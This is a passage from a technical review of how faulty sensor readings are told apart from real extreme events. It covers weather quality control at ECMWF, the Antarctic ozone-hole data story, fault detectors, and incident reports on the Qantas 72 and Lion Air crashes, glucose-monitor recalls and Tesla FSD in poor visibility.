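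The researchers then retrained the model with one camera's view replaced by a black image in 20% of the training samples. Success rose to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera and to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera, although the training had included no frozen images. Training on black images thus gave some protection against images that looked normal but were out of date. A frozen wrist camera remained harder to handle, especially when the robot had no readings of its own joint positions to compare with the image.

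## Quality-control studies: separating a broken sensor from a real event

The MuViS-C tests of detection and replacement assumed a detector that never makes mistakes. Real detectors miss faults and reject good readings. The good readings they reject are often the important ones, because a rule that discards unusual readings also discards accurate readings of unusual events.

### Comparing a reading with a forecast

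The usual test compares a reading $r$ with a prediction $f$ and rejects it if the gap is too large:

$$|r-f| > \alpha\sqrt{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

Here $\sigma_o$ is the typical error of a working sensor, $\sigma_f$ is the typical error of the prediction, and $\alpha$ sets the threshold. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) applies this test to incoming observations, using its own forecast from a few hours earlier as the prediction. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) reports that ECMWF set $\alpha$ to about 5 for many years.

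In a hypothetical example, a thermometer has noise of 0.2 °C and a forecast has a typical error of 2 °C, so the typical gap between reading and forecast is also about 2 °C. Of 10,000 readings, 100 are faulty, with gaps spread evenly between −20 and 20 °C. Another 10 come from a sudden burst of heat that the forecast underestimates by 8 °C on average, give or take 2 °C. The other 9,890 are ordinary.

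| Threshold | Faults missed, of 100 | Real extremes rejected, of 10 | Ordinary readings rejected, of 9,890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 | 9.8 | 450 |
| 6 °C | 30 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 10 °C | 50 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 14 °C | 70 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 6 °C rejects only 0.3% of ordinary readings but 84% of the readings from the heat. The formula assumes that the forecast is as accurate in extreme weather as on other days, which is usually false. A larger $\sigma_f$ in unsettled weather would help, and ECMWF has introduced forecast-error estimates that vary with the weather. Tavolato and Isaksen say this improves quality-control decisions "to some degree".

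No threshold in the table would reliably catch the thermometer that reads 1.5 °C too high, because each gap between its reading and the forecast is too small on its own. Averaging many gaps reveals the offset. If the forecast's errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of 100 gaps has a typical error of 0.2 °C, much smaller than the 1.5 °C offset. ECMWF monitors stations over long periods in this way and blacklists the consistently bad ones before the test runs.

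### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story about rejected data concerns the ozone layer. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA had been measuring ozone from the Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978 but had published nothing about the fall. According to the popular explanation, NASA's computers had discarded the low values. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, teaching material from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives a version in which researchers programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

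The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard a version of the story in which robust statistics led NASA's software to throw away ozone data, and he asked NASA about it. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw data away, but flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a 1.8 mm layer of pure ozone) as possibly wrong, because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. He traced the myth to a colleague who had not worked on the processing and gave a wrong answer on television.

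The flag also had a technical reason. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the satellite measured reflected ultraviolet light, which a program converted into ozone values using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the program could not reliably process anything far outside that range. The flagged values were therefore uncertain even though the fall in ozone was real.

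Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team reached the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984. The number of flags jumped. The team first suspected the satellite instrument, which was well past its design life, and then looked for a ground measurement to compare. The only current one came from the South Pole station, which reported a normal 300 units while the satellite showed less than 180. The station was wrong because its instrument had been read at the wrong wavelengths. The comparison had cast doubt on the working sensor, and the neighbour method of Sharma and colleagues fails in the same way when the neighbour breaks first.

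The South Pole data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite measurements, and in December the team submitted a conference abstract on the low values, five months before Farman's paper appeared. One of Farman's co-authors had already written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low readings at Halley Bay, but the letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data.

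Most of this account comes from the NASA scientists involved, who have a reputation to defend, but the abstract supports their dates. Farman, who was more critical, estimated that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data without anyone noticing, but he gave it credit for not deleting them. His estimate comes from an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than the algorithm. The team noticed the problem because the number of flags rose, and it could reprocess the flagged values because NASA had kept them.

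### The storms of December 1999

ECMWF also has to separate broken sensors from real events, but with less time to decide. Every few hours it combines a short forecast with new observations to produce an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere from which the next forecast starts. Until 2009, its quality control assumed that observation errors followed a bell curve plus a small, flat distribution of gross errors. Under that assumption, a reading far from the forecast contains no information, so its weight falls quickly to almost zero.

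Tavolato and Isaksen checked this against 18 months of gaps between observations and forecasts. After removing blacklisted stations, they found few flat tails. For most types of observation, the gaps followed a bell curve up to one or two standard deviations, and beyond that their frequency fell exponentially, which is the distribution that corresponds to the Huber loss. They concluded that most outliers contain some useful information. They acknowledge that the gaps mix sensor errors with forecast errors, so the shape of the gaps' distribution doesn't prove that sensor errors alone follow the same curve.

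In one exception, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above 0 °C with a minus sign for about three months in 2007, and these errors produced a nearly flat tail. In another, stations in Alpine valleys produced a hump at gaps of 5 to 10 standard deviations, although the stations were working correctly. The forecast model smooths out small valleys and so places the ground too high, which makes its pressure too low.

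The new scheme reduces an observation's weight gradually. If the bell curve ends at one standard deviation, an observation $x$ standard deviations from the forecast has the weight

$$W = \frac{2x-1}{x^2}$$

which is 0.36 at 5 standard deviations and 0.19 at 10. Since doubling the gap roughly halves the weight, the total pull on the analysis hardly grows. That made it safe to relax the rejection threshold from about 5 standard deviations to about 15, which still removes absurdities such as a temperature of zero kelvin. In a test on six weeks of data, the share of land pressure readings rejected outright fell from 0.58% to 0.19%. For winds from drifting buoys it fell from 4.05% to 0.77%.

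During Martin, the second of two storms that struck Europe in December 1999, the old threshold rejected most pressure readings near the centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa (hectopascals). A manual check showed that all the French readings were correct. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, explain that the new method does better here because several outliers that support each other draw the analysis towards them. This narrows the gaps between the outliers and the analysis, which raises the outliers' weights. In the rerun with the new method, every station had a weight of at least 16%, and the storm's centre moved west to match the readings.

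The gain was smaller for the first storm, Lothar. The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, but the minimum in the old analysis was 978.0 hPa. The new quality control lowered that minimum to 976.9 hPa, and a finer grid brought it to 974.3 hPa, so rejected observations explain only a small part of the error. The rest probably arose mainly because the grid was too coarse for such a compact storm.

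The clearest improvement was in a forecast from June 2008, when several weather services' five-day forecasts for Europe were exceptionally poor. ECMWF traced its own failure to rejecting balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them only just outside the limits. Including those readings greatly improved the forecast. Over three months of ordinary weather, the new scheme brought a small improvement in the northern hemisphere and none in the southern. It went into operation in September 2009.

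### A small weight, repeated every hour

Reducing the weight of suspect readings can also fail badly. An Antarctic station's hourly pressure reports had a nearly constant error of 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. Pressure near sea level changes by about 1 hPa for every 8 metres, so the altitude would have been wrong by about 150 metres.

For a week of the test, the relaxed threshold still rejected almost all of the station's readings. Then the gap between the readings and the forecast narrowed slightly, and a few passed. Each had a small weight, but they all had the same error. Twelve hourly readings with a weight of 0.13 have about as much influence as one and a half good readings, and no other station was near enough to counteract them. The analysis moved towards the station's readings, the next forecast started from that analysis, and the gap narrowed further.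 After a few rounds, the forecast had moved about 8 hPa.

ECMWF also had a program to estimate and subtract a station's offset, but only for offsets up to 15 hPa. It started working once the gap was small enough, and then treated the remaining 9 hPa as the station's offset. This left the analysis about 9 hPa too low for the rest of the period. When Tavolato and Isaksen raised the program's limit to 25 hPa, it subtracted 17 hPa after a settling-in period of about 30 readings, and the station became usable. They noticed the error only because they had a second analysis to compare with.

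*DANRA* (2025), a reconstruction of past weather over Denmark, deals with the same fault. Wrong barometer heights are common in the Danish records, and comparing the readings with an existing global reconstruction can reveal them. The team recalculated the pressure from the correct height instead of deleting the readings. They also removed obvious errors by hand before the automatic checks, because the automatic procedure keeps only the observation on the full hour before testing it. If that observation is faulty, the hour has no data, even if there was a good reading ten minutes earlier.

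### Weather models that use raw observations

Most machine learning weather models start from an analysis, so they benefit from its quality control without having any of their own. Newer models also use some observations directly. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that takes in hourly satellite images alongside ECMWF's analysis and learns to predict the temperature and humidity at weather stations. The model uses station readings only as training targets. A broken thermometer can therefore corrupt the model's training, but once the model is in use, the thermometer can affect a forecast only through the analysis.

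The training score also limits the damage. For a forecast distribution $X$ and a reading $y$, the score is

$$E|X-y| - \tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

where $X'$ is a second, independent draw from the forecast. The reading appears only in an absolute error, so a station stuck at 122 °C pulls no harder than one that is a few degrees too warm. This gives no protection against a station with a constant offset, or against corrupted satellite images, which are inputs.

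Models that use observations alone have a harder task, because they may have no earlier forecast to compare a reading with. *HealDA* (2026) reviews several such systems, including FuXi Weather, which does use a short forecast as an extra input. Its developers found this crucial for stable results where observations are sparse. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) measures how much individual observations affect the quality of forecasts from GraphDOP, ECMWF's own observation-only model, and proposes quality control based on that measure as future work. Such a check would judge a reading by how much it worsens the forecast instead of how surprising it is, so it could keep correct readings from a storm.

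The older tests also affect the data that researchers use to train and compare models. *WIND-Bench* (2026), a collection of wind measurements from stations across the United States, applies threshold checks in stages and compares readings with two-hour forecasts. If such a check removes a real gust that the forecast missed, researchers can't tell from a model's score on the remaining data whether it would have predicted that gust.

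### Checking related measurements

A suspicious reading can be compared with correlated sensors instead of a forecast. *Semantic-based Detection of Segment Outliers and Unusual Events for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2014) gives a simple rule for this. If more than half of the correlated sensors also look suspicious, the rule classifies the reading as a real event, and otherwise as an error. It would have correctly accepted the readings from storm Martin, but it would also have accepted the faulty ones from the final days of the Berkeley laboratory data, when dying batteries drove nearly every thermometer to 122 °C.

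Kuo, Li and Kifer (2018), in *Detecting Outliers in Data with Correlated Measures*, had that problem with the same record. Their method predicts one measurement from others, such as temperature from battery voltage and the sensor's age. It assumes that each prediction error comes from either a bell curve or a very heavy-tailed distribution, and estimates the probability that it came from the heavy-tailed one. In the third week, the method flagged many of the overheated readings. In the fourth, 92% of readings were above 122 °C, and the method classified them as normal. It instead flagged readings from sensors whose batteries still had 2.8 volts or more, which may have included the last working sensors.

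The method did better on 143 million taxi trips in Manhattan. Detectors that look for isolated points had flagged long journeys from one end of the island to the other, which were rare but genuine, with fares and times that matched the distance. Kuo and colleagues instead flagged trips whose measurements contradicted each other, and people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the flags that an earlier taxi-specific method had not raised. Their case studies of "atypical events" are mostly equipment problems, such as one supplier's meters recording inconsistent times and satellite positioning failing near bridges. The long journeys, which the method did not flag, are better evidence of how it handles real events.

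Tureis, the smart-home method of Borhani and colleagues, learns the relations between sensors by hiding one sensor at a time and reconstructing its data from the rest. In use, it works as follows:

1. It summarizes each minute of a sensor's data in two or four bits and collects five minutes at a time.
2. A small neural network reconstructs the bits, and the method averages each sensor's reconstruction error over recent windows.
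3. If that average exceeds the largest error seen in 100 hours of fault-free data, the method declares the sensor faulty.
4. It hides the faulty sensor from the network in all later windows, so that the bad data can't conceal a second fault.

The last step isolates the sensor but doesn't repair its readings. In tests on five homes with up to nine residents, Borhani and colleagues injected faults into six-hour stretches of data. They used F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right and the share of faults found, to score how well each method identified the faulty sensor. With a single fault, Tureis improved on three earlier methods by 7.6%, 21.0% and 25.0%. With up to five faults at once, it improved on the two methods that could handle multiple faults by 17.6% and 35.4%.

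It found every drift and every excess-noise fault, and spikes were the hardest to detect. The drift result probably doesn't extend to slow wear. For a thermometer, the four bits record how often it reports and how much its readings jump, but not the temperature. A drift of 0.01 °C a day or a constant offset would leave them practically unchanged. The tests also didn't separately examine unusual days, such as the day of a party, when the normal relations between working sensors might not hold.

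### Outliers and biases in a filter

A *filter* tracks a changing quantity by correcting its estimate with each new reading. In a simple version, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each reading. If the true temperature is constant, a single spike of 14 °C shifts the estimate by 2.8 °C, but only 0.3 °C of that error remains after ten good readings. A constant offset of 1.5 °C shifts the estimate by 0.3 °C at the first reading, but the error grows to 1.34 °C after ten readings and continues to rise towards 1.5 °C.

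The doctoral thesis *Robust Filtering* (Chughtai, 2024) develops separate filters for outliers, which it models as sudden errors with a mean of zero, and biases, which it models as errors with a nonzero mean. The outlier filters can reject readings from individual sensors and keep the rest. The bias filter detects an offset and compensates for it, and another filter handles both kinds of error.

Correcting a faulty sensor's readings keeps information that rejecting them would lose, since a thermometer that always reads 1.5 °C too high still measures every change in temperature correctly. But the filter needs a second sensor or a good model of the temperature to distinguish an offset from a warm day.

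### Delete, reduce the weight, or flag

Kuo and colleagues compared deleting the suspect readings with giving them less weight. With each method, they trained three models to predict temperature in the Berkeley data. The table shows the mean absolute error in °C.

| Training data | Linear regression | Support vector regression | Decision tree | Decision tree, suspect test readings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
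| All readings | 11.94 | 14.10 | 3.53 | 2.15 |
| Suspects deleted | 9.56 | 9.49 | 5.70 | 1.18 |
| Suspects given less weight | 9.56 | 6.91 | 5.66 | 1.19 |

The two responses were about equally good, except in support vector regression, where reducing the weight was clearly better. Both made the decision tree worse on the full test data, which contain the same faults; a tree trained on all readings had probably learned that a low voltage goes with 122 °C. On the test readings that the method did not remove, both responses nearly halved the tree's error, but this comparison favours the method because it chose which readings to remove.

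Neither response suits every fault. The next table combines these results with the cases above and the properties of each fault.

| Suspect reading | Suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error code or impossible value | Delete | It contains no information about the quantity |
| Stuck-at | Delete the whole run | Small weights on identical errors add up |
| Isolated spike | Delete or reduce the weight | Neighbouring readings cover the loss |
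| Excess noise | Reduce the weight | The readings still centre on the truth; at 15 times the normal noise, the best weight is 1/225 |
| Offset or drift | Flag, then correct | The readings still follow changes, and a lower weight leaves the error in them |
| Saturation | Flag and keep as a bound | The true value is at least the limit |
| Possible real extreme | Reduce the weight and flag | Other readings may confirm it later |

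Deletion also has a cost when the fault is mild, as the replacement tests in MuViS-C showed.

Flagging a reading preserves the most information, but it doesn't determine how a model should use the reading. NASA's team could spend months checking its flagged values, whereas a weather forecast has to go out within hours. A live system can give the reading a low weight now and store the original value with its flag, so that someone can restore it before the next model is trained. Someone also has to monitor how often readings are flagged, since a sudden rise means that either the sensor or the conditions it measures have changed.

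## Incident reports: sensor failures in aircraft, glucose monitors and cars

Most fault-injection tests measure only the size of a model's error. In a deployed system, software or people act on the faulty reading, and when someone gets hurt, investigators can sometimes trace every step from the reading to the injury. Such a trace proves that the fault led to harm in a particular way, but it gives little idea of how often that happens, because few people investigate cases where the same fault did no harm. It also can't establish how a different design would have performed.

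### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in or holding on hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to false angle-of-attack values.

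The A330 has three units that process data from its angle-of-attack sensors and other instruments. Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began to send brief, wrong values. The sensor worked, but the unit's processor had probably given the value of one quantity the label of another, such as labelling an altitude as an angle. The unit marked much of its other bad data as invalid, but marked the false angles as valid.

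For most quantities, the flight control computers used the median of the three units, which a single bad unit can't move far. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can be wrong together, and the median then follows them. The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

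1. They compared each unit with the median 25 times a second and rejected it for the rest of the flight if it differed too much for more than a second.
2. As soon as unit 1 or 2 differed too much, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. In normal operation, they limited how fast the value could change.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average without applying the second and third safeguards, so those safeguards could not stop a second spike present at that moment. The computers needed a current value by then because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on a remembered one. The table shows Airbus's simulation of the first dive.

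| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | Far too high | About 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered |
| Between the spikes | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began, during the second | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

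At 26°, two automatic corrections for a high angle of attack together moved the elevators by 10° and pushed the nose down. The limit on the rate of change, which normally reduces sudden errors, delayed the return to the correct value. The corrections lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike lasted less than one. The captain pulled on the control stick during the corrections, but this had no effect. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30° the computers would have switched to a simpler control mode in which one of the two corrections doesn't operate.

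The median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°, so using the median would have blocked the spike. But Airbus had designed the 1.2-second memory in response to a different failure. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and an earlier version of the software rejected the correct reading from sensor 1. The redesign dealt with that shared error but unintentionally let in repeated spikes from a single unit.

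Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen at most a few on any one flight, and assumed that the software could handle any fault in a single unit. Its safety analysis included a dive caused by a falsely high angle, but the only cause it identified for such a reading was a simultaneous error in two units, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Several of the robust training methods rely on a similar assumption, that bad readings are isolated. Duplicating the computers didn't help either. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels in each main computer, but both worked from the same specification.

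The ATSB had unusually good data on how rare the accident was. By the end of 2009, the A330 and the related A340 had flown 28 million hours with no other dive of this kind. But the rate is still very uncertain because it rests on a single event. If such dives happen at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million flight hours to one in 1.1 billion.

The spikes had appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. In 2006, that unit caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. It worked normally after a restart and passed a system test, so it stayed in service.

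Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit with these symptoms. When the fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew did so within 28 seconds. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack readings keep jumping. The ATSB never found what triggered the fault.

### Lion Air Flight 610: an offset in the only sensor used

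On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* that the left angle-of-attack sensor had been replaced the day before the crash, and that the new installation had an undetected offset of 21 degrees.

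The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose when the angle of attack is too high, used only one. A 21° offset turns a normal angle of 5° into 26°, about the same false value that the Qantas computers used. The Qantas spike lasted less than a second, but the offset remained, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The Antarctic barometer distorted ECMWF's analysis in a similar way, through small effects in the same direction that added up.

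The crew was the safeguard against a wrong reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, although the pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing's simulator tests had never included repeated MCAS activations. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not working. KNKT also found faults in maintenance and in the crew's training and performance, so the sensor and software explain only part of the accident.

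Boeing changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The agreement check addresses the sensor fault. The other two changes limit the damage from a false angle that passes the check, whatever its cause.

Engineers wrote the rules for both the Airbus software and MCAS, so the two accidents are evidence about assumptions built into software, not about machine learning. But similar assumptions can enter a learned system through its tests. SensorFault-Bench adds a spike to one reading in the window, so a forecaster could do well on it and still fail when two spikes arrive a certain time apart.

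### Why a check for spikes can miss an offset

A spike is easy to recognize from how the readings change over time, but recognizing a constant offset requires comparing the readings with something else. The table shows several simple checks applied to both faults, assuming only one sensor is wrong and the offset was there from the start.

| Check | Short, repeated spikes | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|
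| Keep the last value after a sudden jump | Works unless a spike is present when the holding period ends | Does nothing, because the reading never jumps |
| Limit how fast the value can change | Makes short spikes smaller | Does nothing |
| Reject a sensor that differs from the others for over a second | Misses shorter spikes | Works if the offset exceeds the threshold |
| Reject a sensor that keeps jumping | Works after a few spikes | Does nothing |
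| Compare two sensors | Works, since the one that jumped is probably wrong | Reveals the fault but not which sensor has it |
| Take the median of three sensors | Works | Works |

Judging from the published logic, the A330's one-second rule would therefore have detected an offset like Lion Air's, provided that its threshold was below 21 degrees. The investigations did not test this inference.

Two sensors were enough for the revised MCAS because the software can stay off when they disagree. The A330's computers need an angle of attack throughout the flight to provide their full protection, so they must select which reading to keep using. A third sensor lets them do this, but only while two of the three are right, which was not the case on the 1991 test flight.

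### Glucose sensors that read too low

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the body that reports the wearer's glucose level every few minutes. In late 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true level, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the warning. The problem affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

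Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by 14 November 2025, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, a copy of the first notice. By 7 January 2026, the number of injuries had risen to 860, with no more deaths reported, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. (The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* describes these as cases since 7 January, but the FDA's figures are totals up to that day.) HealthDay reports that about 60 of the injuries known at the time of the first notice, and none of the deaths, were in the United States.

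These reports associate harm with the fault, but they don't prove that a low reading caused each injury. They also don't give a failure rate. The 3 million sensors might be affected, but an unknown number of them read correctly. The extra 124 injuries in eight weeks could include older cases that people reported only after the warning.

The FDA describes harm that results from how people respond to the readings. Someone who sees falsely low readings for a long time may eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay the insulin that would lower their glucose. The remedy was to stop using the affected sensors and throw them away. The FDA's notices don't describe the software's internal checks, so it's unclear whether the software checked for this kind of persistent error.

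Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically from a sensor's readings. What a low reading does to such a system is an inference from how feedback works, not a finding of the recall. Let $g$ be the true glucose level and $b$ the amount by which the sensor reads too low, so that the reading is $r = g - b$. A controller that keeps adjusting insulin until the reading reaches a target $T$ brings the true level to

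$$g = T + b$$

If the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and the sensor reads 60 too low, the true level settles at 170 while the display shows 110. If the sensor has only ordinary noise, the errors largely cancel over time and the true level stays near 110 on average. A low reading can also trigger a safety cut-off. At a true level of 125, this sensor would read 65, and a pump that stops insulin below 70 would stop it unnecessarily.

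A learned forecaster would pass on the same error. A very simple one might predict glucose half an hour ahead by continuing the trend of the last 15 minutes. If the true level has risen from 190 to 200 in that time, it should predict 220, but the faulty sensor shows a rise from 130 to 140, so it predicts 160. Half an hour later the true level is 220 and the sensor reads 160, so checking the forecast against the sensor shows no error. Records of meals and insulin might reveal the fault, but their effects vary too much from day to day for this to be a reliable check.

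The direction of the fault matters as much as its size. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* concerns other Libre 3 sensors that read too high, which could lead to severe low blood sugar. In the feedback example, a sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too high would bring the true level down to 50 mg/dL, which needs immediate treatment. A sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too low would bring it up to 170 mg/dL, which does harm much more slowly, but the squared error is the same for both faults.

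For those sensors, the FDA advised a fingerstick test whenever symptoms didn't match the reading. The test measures glucose in a drop of blood with a separate meter, which gives an independent check on the sensor.

### Cameras blinded by glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes a car under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

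The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed a person and one that injured another. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers the first phase of the investigation, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that glare or airborne material had degraded the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

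A warning just before impact is of little use. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes come on. The same sun may also dazzle the driver. As with MCAS, the design relied on a person to take over when a reading was wrong but left them very little time to do so.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The investigation may have missed some crashes because of gaps in Tesla's data and labelling, so nine is probably a minimum. Without the distance driven in glare or fog, the count doesn't give a crash rate.

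On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the suspected defect is a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately (NHTSA, 2026). In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the website Electrek. One request concerns a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

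The investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) discussed it on 5 December without mentioning a closure or a recall, but the article is weak evidence because it is AI-generated.

NHTSA's suspicion concerns working cameras. A broken camera may send a black picture, a frozen one or nothing, and software can often detect this without interpreting the scene. Because of ordinary noise, a working camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice, so an exact repeat suggests a freeze. A camera that faces the sun or fog passes such tests because it has recorded the light that reached it, although strong glare can push parts of the image to their maximum value, as in the clipped light sensors at Berkeley. But fog can hide a car and leave an image that looks like an empty road. To recognize the problem, the software has to estimate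 how much of the scene was visible to the camera.

The remedies also differ. A mechanic can replace a broken camera, and a second camera beside it can take over until then. Glare or fog would affect both cameras, so the backup has to be a different kind of sensor, such as radar, whose radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued against this, saying that conflicting data from different sensors are riskier than relying on one kind, 试驾备忘录 reports. The objection has some force, since a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. But a driver-assistance system can still detect from the disagreement that something is wrong, and respond by slowing down and alerting the driver early.

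This is the only one of the four cases in which a learned model played a central part. The model is Tesla's vision software, which Tesla trains on data from its cars. NHTSA's findings don't separate that model's errors from the degradation detector's, and they don't compare these cars with similar ones that have radar. The July requests cover an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and the tests and data behind it, which may provide that comparison.
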